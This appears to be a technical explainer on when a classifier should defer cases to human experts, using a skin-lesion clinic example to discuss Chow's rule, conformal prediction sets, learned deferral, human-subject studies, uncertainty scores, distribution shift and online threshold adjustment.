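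The implied trade-off between errors and deferrals also changes with the mix of patients. If the clinic added 1,000 obviously harmless moles that the model always got right, the error rate at the threshold that now fails would drop from 10% to about 4%. After recalibration, the model could accept doubtful images that it now defers, even though the risk for those patients would be unchanged. Chow's rule would still send their images to a dermatologist.

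## When the human would do better than the model

So far, every deferral has had the same loss, d, which includes the loss from the human's mistakes. This works only if the human is equally reliable on every case. Suppose the clinic's model has a 60% chance of labelling a blurred photograph correctly, and a dermatologist has a 55% chance. For a sharp photograph of an unusual mole, the model has an 85% chance and the dermatologist 99%. At d = 0.35, Chow's rule defers only the blurred photograph, which the dermatologist is more likely than the model to get wrong. The expected number of correct labels is then 0.55 + 0.85 = 1.40, compared with 1.45 if the model labelled both photographs. Deferring only the sharp photograph would give 1.59.

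The clinic also needs to know how often the dermatologist is right. A better measure of the model's uncertainty would not help, because the model's probabilities in this example are already exact.

### Comparing the two error rates

For a fixed model, Soen and colleagues give the best rule as deferring a case x when

E[loss of the model − loss of the expert | x] ≥ c,

where c is the cost of consulting the expert, apart from the expert's mistakes. If every error has a loss of 1, the model should defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by at least c. The difference is −0.05 for the blurred photograph and 0.14 for the sharp one, so at c = 0.05 the model should defer only the sharp one. If the expert has the same error rate e on every case, the rule becomes Chow's rule with d = e + c. The clinic's d of 0.35 would fit a dermatologist who is wrong 30% of the time and whose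 time costs 0.05 per image.

The clinic has to estimate the expert's error rate before asking the expert. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a system to make this comparison from the input. The training cases need both a confirmed label and the expert's answer. One method gives each case the value 1 if only the model was right, −1 if only the expert was right, and 0 otherwise. A network then learns to predict this value for new cases, and the system defers when the prediction is −c or lower. Some methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Post-hoc methods train only the rule for a finished classifier, which takes much less computation when the classifier is large.

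Soen and colleagues propose a post-hoc method based on weights. Each training case gets a weight of exp(−loss/γ) for the model and another for the expert, where γ is a positive number that the user chooses. With γ = 0.5, a correct answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight 0.135. The weights produce two versions of the data, one that favours the model and one that favours the expert. The system defers where the ratio of the model's version to the expert's is low. Before rescaling, the ratio for the blurred photograph is

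(0.60 + 0.40 × 0.135) / (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.135) = 1.07.

For the sharp photograph the ratio is 0.88, so a threshold of 1 gives the right decision for both photographs. Soen and colleagues estimate the ratio for new images by training a second classifier to tell the two weighted versions apart. The clinic can then change the deferral rate without retraining by moving the threshold on that classifier's output.

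Soen and colleagues also relate this method to Chow's rule. They multiply the true probability of each label by exp(−loss/γ), using the expert's loss if that label is correct, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This raises the probability of labels that the expert would get right. They prove that whenever their method defers, a Chow-type comparison of the two losses under these reweighted probabilities would defer too. They see this as a way to defer cases whose ambiguity the expert can resolve.

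The density-ratio method does not defer every case in which the reweighted probabilities favour the human. Suppose a dermatologist would call the clinic's image a melanoma. With γ = 0.5, reweighting changes the probabilities from 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08 to 0.29, 0.68 and 0.03. The comparison then favours the dermatologist by nearly 0.4, although the model's label is more than three times as likely to be right. The method would keep the image, because the density ratio is 2.3. Reweighted probabilities therefore limit which cases the method can defer, but they would be a poor deferral rule on their own.

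The "experts" in the paper's tests were mostly larger neural networks rather than people. On clean data, a plain confidence threshold did about as well as the learned rules. When the training data had wrong or scarce labels, or the expert was a specialist, the density-ratio method usually came first or second. The confidence threshold did extremely badly in one test on skin images, where the expert had seen only a fifth of the training examples outside its specialty. The method that predicts 1, 0 or −1 did well in that test but failed in a similar one on pathology images. Learning about the expert seems most useful when the expert's accuracy varies a lot between cases.

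### Choosing among several experts

A clinic with several dermatologists also has to decide which of them should see the image. Bary and colleagues use the conformal set to choose. If the set contains several labels, the model cannot tell them apart, and the case goes to the expert with the best record on those labels. They score each expert by a measure they call segregativity, which is the share of correct answers among past cases where the true label and the expert's answer were both in the set.

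For the set {harmless mole, melanoma}, the clinic would choose a dermatologist who is right 92% of the time on these two labels and 70% overall over one who is right 75% of the time on these labels and 85% overall. It can settle ties by overall accuracy or by cost.

One weakness of the score is that it ignores answers outside the set. Suppose an expert has seen 20 moles and 20 melanomas, called 10 of the melanomas "other", and made one mistake on the remaining 30 images. The expert scores 29/30, or 97%, despite getting only 29 of the 40 right. A colleague who mixed up 4 of the 40 would score 90%, so the case would go to the first expert. The score makes more sense if experts have to choose from the set.

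Bary and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, using three network designs and five random seeds. CIFAR10-H contains labels that 2,571 people gave to photographs in ten classes, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. It covers only test images, so they generated expert labels for the training images from people's recorded patterns of confusion. HAM10000, the collection of skin images, has no such human labels, so the researchers simulated nine experts with accuracies from 14% (chance level for seven classes) to 80%.

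The method needs no training, but each expert must label some cases so that the system can calculate the scores and choose α. The table compares the method's results for one network design, ResNet-18, with those of a learned method from Verma and colleagues (2023), using the version that starts from a trained classifier.

| | CIFAR10-H: accuracy | Deferred | Labels per expert | HAM10000: accuracy | Deferred | Labels per expert |
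|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 0% | – | 81.2% | 0% | – |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | – | 80.6% | 100% | – |
| Learned deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 |
| Conformal set and expert's record | 99.2% | 49% | 1,500 | 89.6% | 39% | 840 |

On HAM10000, the conformal method was more than 8 percentage points more accurate than either the model or the best expert alone. It was also more accurate than the learned method with one of the other two networks, and slightly less accurate with the third (90.0% against 90.2%). However, it deferred 32% to 39% of the images, compared with 7% to 15% for the learned method. Bary and colleagues attribute this difference to the learned method's extra training of the classifier, which made the classifier 4 to 5 points more accurate. The comparison therefore doesn't show which deferral rule is better for a given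 classifier.

They report needing up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert. That figure comes from CIFAR10-H, where the learned method without a trained classifier needed at least 17,196 labels per expert to reliably outperform theirs. The version of the learned method in the table needed at least 11,407, which reduces the saving to 87%.

The method never checks whether the chosen expert would do better than the model. If the set for the blurred photograph has two labels, the photograph goes to a dermatologist even if no dermatologist can tell those two labels apart as well as the model can. Choosing α for the highest joint accuracy corrects this only on average. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good on all images with the same label, whereas learned methods can use other features of a case. Simulated experts cannot show how well that assumption fits real dermatologists.

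A clinic could also ask more than one person. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, select a group of experts for each case, have them choose from the conformal set, and combine their answers, typically by majority vote. In simulations with real people's labels, selecting the experts this way was more accurate than using a random group.

### Showing people the prediction set

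Showing the human the model's prediction set as well as the image may change the human's accuracy, and so may change the best deferral rule. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as the three labels.

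The table shows the effects on accuracy. Each effect size is the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the standard deviation among participants.

| Task | Average conformal set | Effect against no help | Effect against three labels | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 classes) | 1.68 labels | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions (10 classes) | 2.49 labels | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
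| Names (10 classes) | 1.82 labels | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

All six effects were statistically significant. On emotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. There was no consistent effect on speed.

On emotions and names, however, the model alone was more accurate than people with either kind of help. The conformal sets helped people most when they contained a single label, but a system that follows the single-label rule never sends those cases to a human. People without help did worse on cases with larger sets, so the cases that such a system defers tend to be hard for humans too. Human and model errors were only partly uncorrelated here, whereas Bary and colleagues justify deferral by citing evidence that such errors tend to be uncorrelated.

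A larger study, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), found less benefit. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 classes. They saw either no prediction, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Four of each person's images were ordinary, and the other twelve were heavily distorted, for example by blur or frost. On ordinary images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than those with the top label or top ten, and sometimes less so. On distorted images, the sets gave an advantage that Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, called slight in a blog post.

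This is probably because the sets grew when the model did poorly. On the hard distorted images, they averaged about 60 labels and contained the right one 90% of the time, compared with only 40% for the top ten labels. The researchers had selected these images, and coverage on distorted images in general was closer to 80%.

Participants in both studies could choose a label outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose freely. People also did better with smaller sets, except on very easy images. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains the advantage of forced choice. With free choice, people sometimes found the right label when the set omitted it, but they more often gave a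 wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

Forcing a person to choose from a prediction set can cause what *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) calls counterfactual harm. If the set omits the right label, even a person who would have chosen it unaided has to give a wrong answer. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the set's coverage. When the set has a single label, the person has nothing to decide, so the system might as well accept that label without asking.

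### What a set tells a person to do

Hullman and colleagues object that a conformal set gives a person no clear guidance on the case at hand. Its coverage is an average over cases, and it doesn't show which of its labels is more credible. The clinic's image, with probabilities of 0.70 for harmless mole and 0.22 for melanoma, got the set {harmless mole, melanoma} at α = 0.10. An image with those two probabilities swapped would get the same set, though it would need much more urgent attention.

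Hullman and colleagues show that people misunderstand how the sets arise if they give the labels in the set a total probability of 0.90 and divide it according to how common each diagnosis is. If 85% of images show harmless moles and 10% melanomas, this method gives melanoma a probability of 0.09 for both images. Someone who knew how often each set occurs with each diagnosis could do better, but they would be using those frequencies instead of the coverage guarantee.

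A calibrated probability is easier to use, because a doctor can weigh it against the losses from different mistakes. But it reflects only the information the model has, so a dermatologist who also knows that a mole has changed recently should arrive at a different probability. Hullman and colleagues also criticise studies that judge decisions only by accuracy, because this treats a missed melanoma like any other error.

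A prediction set can determine the decision when a person knows only its coverage guarantee and wants the best worst-case result. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that this person should choose the action whose largest possible loss over the labels in the set is smallest. If a missed melanoma has a loss of 5 and other errors a loss of 1, this means treating the mark as a melanoma in both images above, so the rule suits only people who want to be that cautious.

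In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people benefited from conformal sets without any instructions on how to use them. They chose a label from the set 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, close to the coverage the researchers had told them.

Another approach gives a guarantee that depends on the human's own judgement. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) have the human propose a set of labels, which the model then revises. The method aims for the smallest final set that meets two conditions:

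- If the human's set contains the true label, the final set omits it with probability at most ε.
- If the human's set omits the true label, the final set contains it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The best solution uses one probability cut-off for labels that the human proposed and another for the rest. Suppose a dermatologist proposes {harmless mole, other} for the clinic's image, and the cut-offs are 0.10 for proposed labels and 0.20 for new ones. The model removes "other", which has a probability of 0.08, and adds melanoma, at 0.22. To find the cut-offs, the clinic sorts its calibration cases by whether the human's set contained the true label and applies the usual conformal calculation to each group. A good dermatologist misses few cases, so the group for the second condition may be small. With δ = 0.10, the method needs at least 9 cases in that group before it can exclude any label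 that the human left out.

In a test on very noisy photographs, human sets of two labels had 80% coverage. The joint sets had 90% coverage with an average of 1.49 labels, compared with 1.65 for the model alone at the same coverage. Each human set contained the labels that several people had chosen most often, so one person's sets might be worse. The two guarantees mean that the model will seldom remove a dermatologist's correct diagnosis. They do not rank the remaining labels, and the dermatologist cannot know which of the two conditions applies to the current image.

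*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations in which both sides revise their sets. People may change their behaviour in response to the model, so the calibration cases and new cases may no longer be exchangeable. The method therefore adjusts its thresholds after each case, once the true answer is known. After T cases, the share of cases with a violation is at most the target plus (1 + η)/(ηT), however people behave, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 cases, the share exceeds the target by at most 0.011.

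They tested it with 50 people, who each estimated the number of shapes in 20 briefly shown pictures. Each guess was a range of three whole numbers, and a language model gave its own set in reply. In the version with the strictest targets, people whose first guess contained the right number dropped it in 35.3% of trials when the model's set omitted it and in 5.1% when the model's set included it. The model may have omitted the right number mostly in harder pictures, which could explain part of this gap. But the researchers assigned people at random to versions with different targets, and those with the looser limit on harm gave up correct answers more often.

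### Limits on human workload

Dermatologists have limited time, and Bary and colleagues warn that overworked experts make more mistakes. Soen and colleagues note that capping the share of deferred cases has the same effect as adding a fixed penalty for each deferral. The best use of limited capacity is to rank cases by how much more likely the expert is than the model to be right, then defer from the top until capacity runs out or the expert is no longer more likely to be right.

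Suppose the clinic gets 100 images a day, of these four kinds:

| Kind of image | Number | Model right | Dermatologist right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 20 | 60% | 55% | −0.05 |
| Partly hidden by hair | 20 | 70% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Sharp, unusual mole | 10 | 85% | 99% | 0.14 |
| Sharp, ordinary mole | 50 | 95% | 97% | 0.02 |

The next table compares two ways to choose which images the dermatologist reviews in a day. One defers the images on which the model is least confident, and the other those with the largest gain.

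| Daily capacity | Correct labels, by model confidence | Correct labels, by gain | Smallest gain deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | – |
| 20 | 81.0 | 84.4 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 0.02 |

The capacity determines the deferral threshold, which is the smallest gain among the deferred cases. This threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.02 as capacity rises from 20 to 50. With a capacity of 100, ranking by gain leaves 20 places unused because the dermatologist would do worse than the model on blurred images. Ranking by confidence with a capacity of 20 gives worse results than not deferring at all.

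In the system of Bary and colleagues, a clinic that uses APS or RAPS and is short of experts can raise α above the value that maximizes joint accuracy, which reduces deferrals but increases errors. If each expert can take only a limited number of cases, the best one for a case may already be busy, so the clinic should compare the model with the best expert still available. Some learned methods account for each expert's capacity, including one by Alves and colleagues (2024) that also allows for unequal losses for different errors.

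A workload limit can also conflict with an error target. The model with a 24% error rate had to defer at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% target, so a clinic that could review only 10% of cases could not meet the target at any threshold. The target excludes the human's mistakes. If the model accepts 70% of cases with a 10% error rate, and the dermatologist is wrong on 20% of the rest, 13% of all cases get a wrong label.

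A fixed threshold limits only the average daily workload. If it defers 20% of images on average, and the clinic gets 100 independent images a day, the number deferred will exceed 20 on about 44% of days. Lowering the average to 14% reduces this to about 4% of days but leaves much of the dermatologist's time unused. If patients can wait until the evening for an answer, the clinic can instead rank the whole day's images and defer exactly as many as the dermatologist can see.

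## Which measure picks out the right cases in tests

How well deferral works depends on how well the uncertainty score ranks the images, however the clinic sets its threshold. Researchers usually test the ranking with an accuracy–rejection curve. They sort test cases by the score, remove the most uncertain ones, and measure the model's accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for every deferral rate, and the curve rises if the score is useful.

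The clinic's earlier counts for 1,000 labelled images give these points:

| Share deferred | 0% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the rest | 76% | 90% | 92.5% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all deferral rates, here about 0.92. A random order would give a flat line and an area of 0.76. A score that ranked all 240 errors first for deferral would give 0.97, from the formula p + p·ln(1/p), where p is the accuracy without deferral. A model that is right 98% of the time would get 0.98 from a random order, which is more than the clinic's model could get from a perfect order. So areas are comparable only between scores for the same predictions, unless they are rescaled. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area so that the best possible score gets 0 and a random order gets 1.

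The curve doesn't measure coverage, because it depends only on the order of the cases. If all of a model's predicted chances of error were halved, the curve would stay the same, although Chow's rule would then accept many more images. Good coverage also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. Löhr and colleagues judge credal sets by how often they contain the true label distribution and by how narrow they are. If a method returned the set of all possible distributions for every image, its sets would always contain the true one, but all images would tie and the ranking would be random.

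The area also averages over deferral rates a clinic would never use. If two curves cross, the score with the larger area may do worse at the 20% deferral rate the clinic can handle.

### Conformal p-values against set size

Chau and colleagues used these curves to compare their two measures based on p-values with the size of the conformal set. They took pretrained networks for four image collections, computed APS scores, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives the area in percent. For set size, it shows the results at the best and worst of five error levels from 0.01 to 0.30.

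| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest p-value | 97.3 | 88.2 | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| Weighted sum of p-values | 97.7 | 88.3 | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| Set size, best α | 97.4 | 86.8 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Set size, worst α | 93.7 | 81.5 | 98.0 | 92.7 |

Set size did worst at an error level (α) of 0.30 on all four collections. At that level most sets contain very few labels, so many images tie. The best α was 0.01 on three collections and 0.05 on CIFAR-100. When Chau and colleagues used the same measures to choose which cases to label for training, small values of α sometimes did worse. Anyone using set size therefore has to search for a suitable α, while the p-value measures don't need one.

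With a well-chosen α, the p-values have only a small advantage, about a tenth of a point on Caltech. The weighted sum can be zero when two labels fit equally well, which is a flaw in theory but did no visible harm here. The test compared only conformal measures, so it doesn't show that either p-value measure ranks images better than the network's highest probability, which has few ties and needs no calibration data.

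### Scores from credal sets

González-García and colleagues tested several scores for credal sets on 64 tabular datasets. Their total score is the worst-case chance of error that Γ-maximin uses, and their aleatoric score ranks cases by the lowest chance of error under any distribution in the set. The table gives average areas in percent.

| Score | Up to 10 labels (59 datasets) | More than 10 labels (5 datasets) |
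|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, lowest chance of error | 89.2 | 92.9 |
| Total | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| Epistemic, half the largest distance | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| Epistemic, entropy difference | 79.5 | 84.5 |

The epistemic scores did worst because they leave out the part of the error that comes from ambiguous cases. The aleatoric and total scores performed similarly, so it mattered little whether the ranking used the most or the least favourable distribution in the set.

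The choice among epistemic scores mattered more. The generalised Hartley measure reached 87.1 on the datasets with few labels, about the same as the distance score, but took an average of 8.7 seconds per dataset, compared with 0.004 for the distance score. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau and colleagues found a similar pattern with credal sets from ten models. Their score, the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any set of labels, did about as well as the Hartley measure and better than the entropy difference. It is exactly twice the distance score in the table, so the two rank cases identically.

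With 100 labels, the largest gap is as impractical to compute as the Hartley measure. Chau and colleagues replaced the gap with an upper bound on it, 1 minus the sum of the labels' lower probabilities. This bound still outperformed the entropy difference.

These studies compare credal scores with one another, but *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) compares a credal classifier with several methods that approximate a Bayesian posterior. The classifier learns from sets of label distributions. If eight of ten annotators call a mark harmless, the set contains every distribution that gives "harmless" a probability of at least 0.8. One output of the network minimizes the highest loss over this set, and another minimizes the lowest. The prediction is the average of the two outputs, and the uncertainty score is the distance between them.

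On CIFAR-10H, whose photographs have about 50 human labels each, the credal classifier had an area of 97.1%. An ensemble of five networks with the same accuracy had 96.9%, dropout had 96.6%, and a method that learns a distribution over label probabilities had 97.2%. When the training labels were another network's predictions on CIFAR-100, the credal classifier had an area of 90.6% and the ensemble had 86.5%. Part of that gap came from the credal classifier's higher accuracy without deferral, which was 77.2% against 72.7%. On a scale where 0 is the best area possible at each classifier's accuracy and 1 is the area from a random order, the credal classifier scores 0.33 and the ensemble 0.40. With artificially softened labels, the ensemble had the slightly larger area on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

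The credal classifier requires training one network instead of five, so it is useful even if it only matches an ensemble. But none of the tests described here compares conformal, Bayesian and credal scores for the same predictions, so they don't show which of the three approaches ranks cases best.

### Regret as a target

A score does better on an accuracy–rejection curve when it flags errors of any kind, including those that no predictor could avoid. Paplhám and colleagues also test whether a score identifies cases with high regret, which is the model's expected loss minus that of an ideal predictor. They replace accuracy with average regret among the accepted cases and compute the area under the curve in the same way.

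They then ask what the best rule is when a system has limits on both. Let A(x) be the aleatoric part of the expected loss for case x and E(x) the regret, so the total is A(x) + E(x). The aim is to accept as many cases as possible while keeping the average loss among accepted cases at or below r and the average regret at or below γ. Put a price w₁ on exceeding the first limit and w₂ on exceeding the second. Accepting a case is worth 1, so the system should accept it when

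w₁(A + E − r) + w₂(E − γ) ≤ 1.

Collecting terms gives a weight of w₁ on A and w₁ + w₂ on E. After rescaling, the rule is to accept when

(1 − λ)A(x) + λE(x) ≤ τ, with λ between 1/2 and 1.

Regret therefore never gets less weight than aleatoric uncertainty. At λ = 1/2, the limit on regret has no effect, and the rule uses total uncertainty, as Chow's rule does. At λ = 1, the rule uses regret alone.

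Suppose one image has true probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the model picks the most likely label. The model's chance of error is 0.64, but its regret is zero. Another image has true probabilities of 0.58 for melanoma and 0.42 for a harmless mole, and the model calls it harmless. Here its chance of error is 0.58 and its regret is 0.16. Ranking by total uncertainty sends the first image to a human before the second, and ranking by regret reverses that order. The order switches when λ is about 0.58.

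The right weight depends on who receives the case. If a dermatologist looks at the same photograph and does as well as the ideal predictor, the gain from deferring equals the regret, so sending the first image would achieve nothing. If the dermatologist orders a biopsy that settles the diagnosis, the gain is the model's whole chance of error, so total uncertainty is the right score. The same is true if the dermatologist has the same error rate on every image, as under Chow's rule.

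The conflict is limited when all errors have equal losses. If the model's label is not the most probable one, its true probability is below 0.5, so any case with regret has a chance of error above 0.5. If the clinic knew the true probabilities, Chow's rule with d at or below 0.5 would defer every such case.

### Fourteen methods on repeated human labels

Measuring regret requires the true label distribution for each case, which Paplhám and colleagues approximated with the answers of many annotators. They used CIFAR-10H, eight smaller image collections of subjects such as plankton and tree species, and a collection of faces whose apparent age several people had guessed. The fourteen methods included dropout, deep ensembles, a Laplace approximation and networks that output a distribution over label probabilities.

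They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic scores did on regret and on each of three other tasks. The first was detecting images from a different collection. The second was active learning, where the score is used to choose which cases to label before retraining. The third was selective prediction, where the score should identify the cases with the highest expected loss. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the one for regret, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

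| Agreement with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | Smaller collections (median) | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting similar / very different images | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 (one figure) | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret again, new random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that noise alone does not explain the low figures. A method that is good at spotting unfamiliar images can be poor at finding the cases where the model does worse than it should. These figures use logarithmic loss for the classifiers. With squared or 0–1 loss, agreement between regret and detection of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10H was higher, between 0.22 and 0.53.

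The ideal score differs between tasks. The best detector of unfamiliar images uses the ratio between an image's densities in the new and old collections, which doesn't depend on the labels. A mole photographed against an unusual background may be unfamiliar but easy to diagnose. In active learning, the best score for choosing a single case to label is how much retraining on it is expected to reduce regret across the whole population. An image with high regret is not worth labelling if nothing like it appears again. When Paplhám and colleagues used true regret to choose which images to label, the results on the smaller collections were close to or worse than those from random choice.

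Selective prediction agreed with regret because expected loss and regret put the cases in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99 on CIFAR-10H. This link weakens as models improve and most of their remaining errors become unavoidable. Training on the full distribution of annotators' answers instead of one label per image lowered regret's median share of the loss on the smaller collections from 59% to 37%. On one collection of tree photographs, the agreement between ranking methods by selective prediction and ranking them by regret then fell to 0.25.

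In principle, separate estimates of aleatoric uncertainty and regret would help most in such cases. Paplhám and colleagues looked for this benefit on two collections. The best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was only 4% closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone on one collection and 9% closer on the other, and both sums remained far from the optimum.

A clinic should therefore choose a deferral score by its accuracy–rejection curve on the clinic's own labelled images, near the deferral rate it expects to use. If it also has the dermatologist's answers, it can plot the joint accuracy of the model and the dermatologist instead. A score's success at detecting unfamiliar images is a poor reason to choose it for ordinary cases, though it may matter once the images change.

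### When new cases differ from the old ones

A score can pass all these tests and still fail after a clinic changes its camera. Conformal prediction assumes that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, and a new camera breaks that assumption. If correct diagnoses get worse scores on the new images, coverage falls below its target, and the drop can't be seen from the prediction sets alone. The error guarantees for accepted cases rely on the same assumption, so they fail too.

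Reweighting can repair this if only the mix of images has changed, while images with the same features still have the same chance of each diagnosis. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do it. Each calibration case gets a weight w, the ratio of how common such an image is now to how common it was before. The p-value of a label becomes

The weighted conformal p-value is the weight of the new case plus the weights of the calibration cases that fit at least as badly, divided by the weight of the new case plus all the calibration weights.

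Suppose phone images used to make up 10% of the clinic's images and now make up half, and 9 of its 99 calibration images came from phones. Phone images get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the others get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The calibration weights add up to 95 and a new phone image adds 5, so its smallest possible p-value is 5/100 = 0.05, instead of 0.01 without weights. The sets get larger where relevant data are scarce. For a kind of image that never appeared before, the weight is infinite, so every p-value is 1 and the model defers.

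In practice the clinic has to estimate the weights, and errors in them undermine the guarantee. Reweighting also fails if the diagnoses themselves have changed, for example because a new disease produces marks that look like harmless moles.

A Bayesian model can cope with a new mix of images if its likelihood is also right for them and its parameters have not changed. Its uncertainty then grows with distance from the training data. For a straight line fitted to data with known noise and a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the line is about four times as large at four standard deviations from the average input as at the average. But if the true relationship bends outside the range of the data, even the wider interval may miss it. Agreement within an ensemble offers even less assurance, as with the photograph of a burn.

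Credal methods assume that the true distribution for the new image is in the credal set. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model, an image with no similar past cases has a range of 0 to 1 for every label, so Γ-maximin defers it. This protection depends on how the software measures similarity. If new images look like the old ones but have different diagnoses, the range can be narrow and wrong.

### Adjusting the threshold as cases arrive

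Online adjustment doesn't require a description of how the data have changed. In a version that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the system changes its working error level after each case:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which enlarges later sets, and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore balances nine hits. Adding up the changes over T cases shows that the miss rate differs from the target by the total change in the working level, divided by γT. The working level can't drift far beyond 0 or 1, because a set with every label never misses and an empty set always does. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches the target whatever happens to the data.

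Kotte tested a related rule on language models, which accepts an output only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The table shows how often a fixed threshold and an adjusted one missed the error target.

| Change in the data | Fixed threshold | Online adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Later part of the same dataset | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Difficult cases up to three times as common | up to 56% | under 12% |
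| A different dataset | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

In the last test, Kotte calibrated models on news text and used them on social media or Wikipedia, or calibrated them on trivia questions and used them on search queries. The target was a 10% error rate, but the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases. To meet the target, any method would have had to defer at least a third of the cases at the lowest error rate and at least 82% at the highest. Kotte tried seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. Each missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers and met it on the other two by deferring nearly every case.

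This is weak evidence against online adjustment, because the published rule appears to move the confidence threshold in the wrong direction. After an error, it lowers the confidence needed for acceptance, so the model accepts more cases. The results fit that reading. One model deferred only 1% of the social media cases and was wrong on 53% of the rest. Larger steps also reduced the average deferral rate from 59% to 26%, whereas a cautious rule would have deferred more.

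Reversing the sign would not fully solve the problem because the rule, like conformal risk control, assigns zero loss to deferrals. It therefore limits errors as a share of all cases rather than of accepted cases.

Kotte also tested a monitor that is given the correct answer for every case, including the deferred ones. For each candidate threshold, it tracks the error rate on all past cases that the threshold would have accepted, with an upper bound that holds at every moment with high probability. It accepts new cases only at thresholds whose bound is within the target. On the 16 transfers, it certified no threshold and deferred everything, so it never missed the target. On structured records with a 10% target, however, it accepted 65% of one model's outputs and made no errors. With a looser target of 40%, it accepted 56% of the cases in one transfer from news to social media.

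The monitor's bound covers the average error rate since the start, so it can react slowly. If 1,000 cases pass without error and the next 100 have a 50% error rate, the average is still below 5%.

### Labels for accepted cases

Both the online rule and the monitor need feedback on whether the model was wrong. Kotte considers a system that gets this feedback only for accepted cases, and proves that it cannot keep the error rate among them below a target at every moment under arbitrary changes. An adversary can wait for the first accepted case and make it wrong, which gives an error rate of 100%. The argument would still hold if the system also got feedback on deferred cases, because the adversary acts after the decision. The monitor avoids this limit only because its guarantee covers average risk over all cases that would have passed a threshold, not actual errors among those it accepted.

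Labels for deferred cases are useful in practice because, without them, a system that has become cautious accepts too few cases to detect when conditions improve.

A clinic usually has the opposite gap. The dermatologist labels the deferred images, but nobody checks the accepted ones. If the model wrongly calls a mole harmless, the clinic may not find out for years, if ever. The online rule would have no value for "miss" in the cases where an error does harm. Using only the deferred images would not fix this, since they are harder than the accepted ones and provide little information about them.

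One remedy is to send a random sample of accepted images to the dermatologist as well. If the model accepts 1,000 images a month and the clinic checks 5% of them, it can expect to find 2.5 errors if the error rate is 5% and 7.5 if it is 15%. A sharp drop in accuracy would usually show within a month or two, but a small one could take much longer. To use the sample for online adjustment, the clinic can count each error 20 times, which gives the right total on average but makes the threshold jump more. The 50 checks also take up time that the dermatologist could have spent on deferred images.

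## Agents that act step by step and ask for help

So far, the clinic's model has made one decision per image. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one can affect the next. For example, the clinic's agent might read the photograph, look up the patient's history, book an appointment and write to the patient. If each step has a prediction set with 95% coverage and misses are independent, the probability that the sets contain the right action at all of ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

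Misses are seldom independent. The share of runs without a miss could be anywhere from 50%, if no two misses fell in the same run, to 95%, if they all fell in the same runs. A clinic that knows only the coverage of each step can therefore guarantee no more than 50%. Using α = 0.01 at each step would guarantee 90% however the misses were related, but the clinic would then need at least 99 calibration cases for a step before it could exclude any action at that step.

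*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) defines trajectory coverage as the probability that every set in a run contains the true label. Nobody can monitor it during use because the true labels are unknown. An operator can observe how often the agent asks for help, but this rate does not measure trajectory coverage, just as the acceptance rate does not measure coverage.

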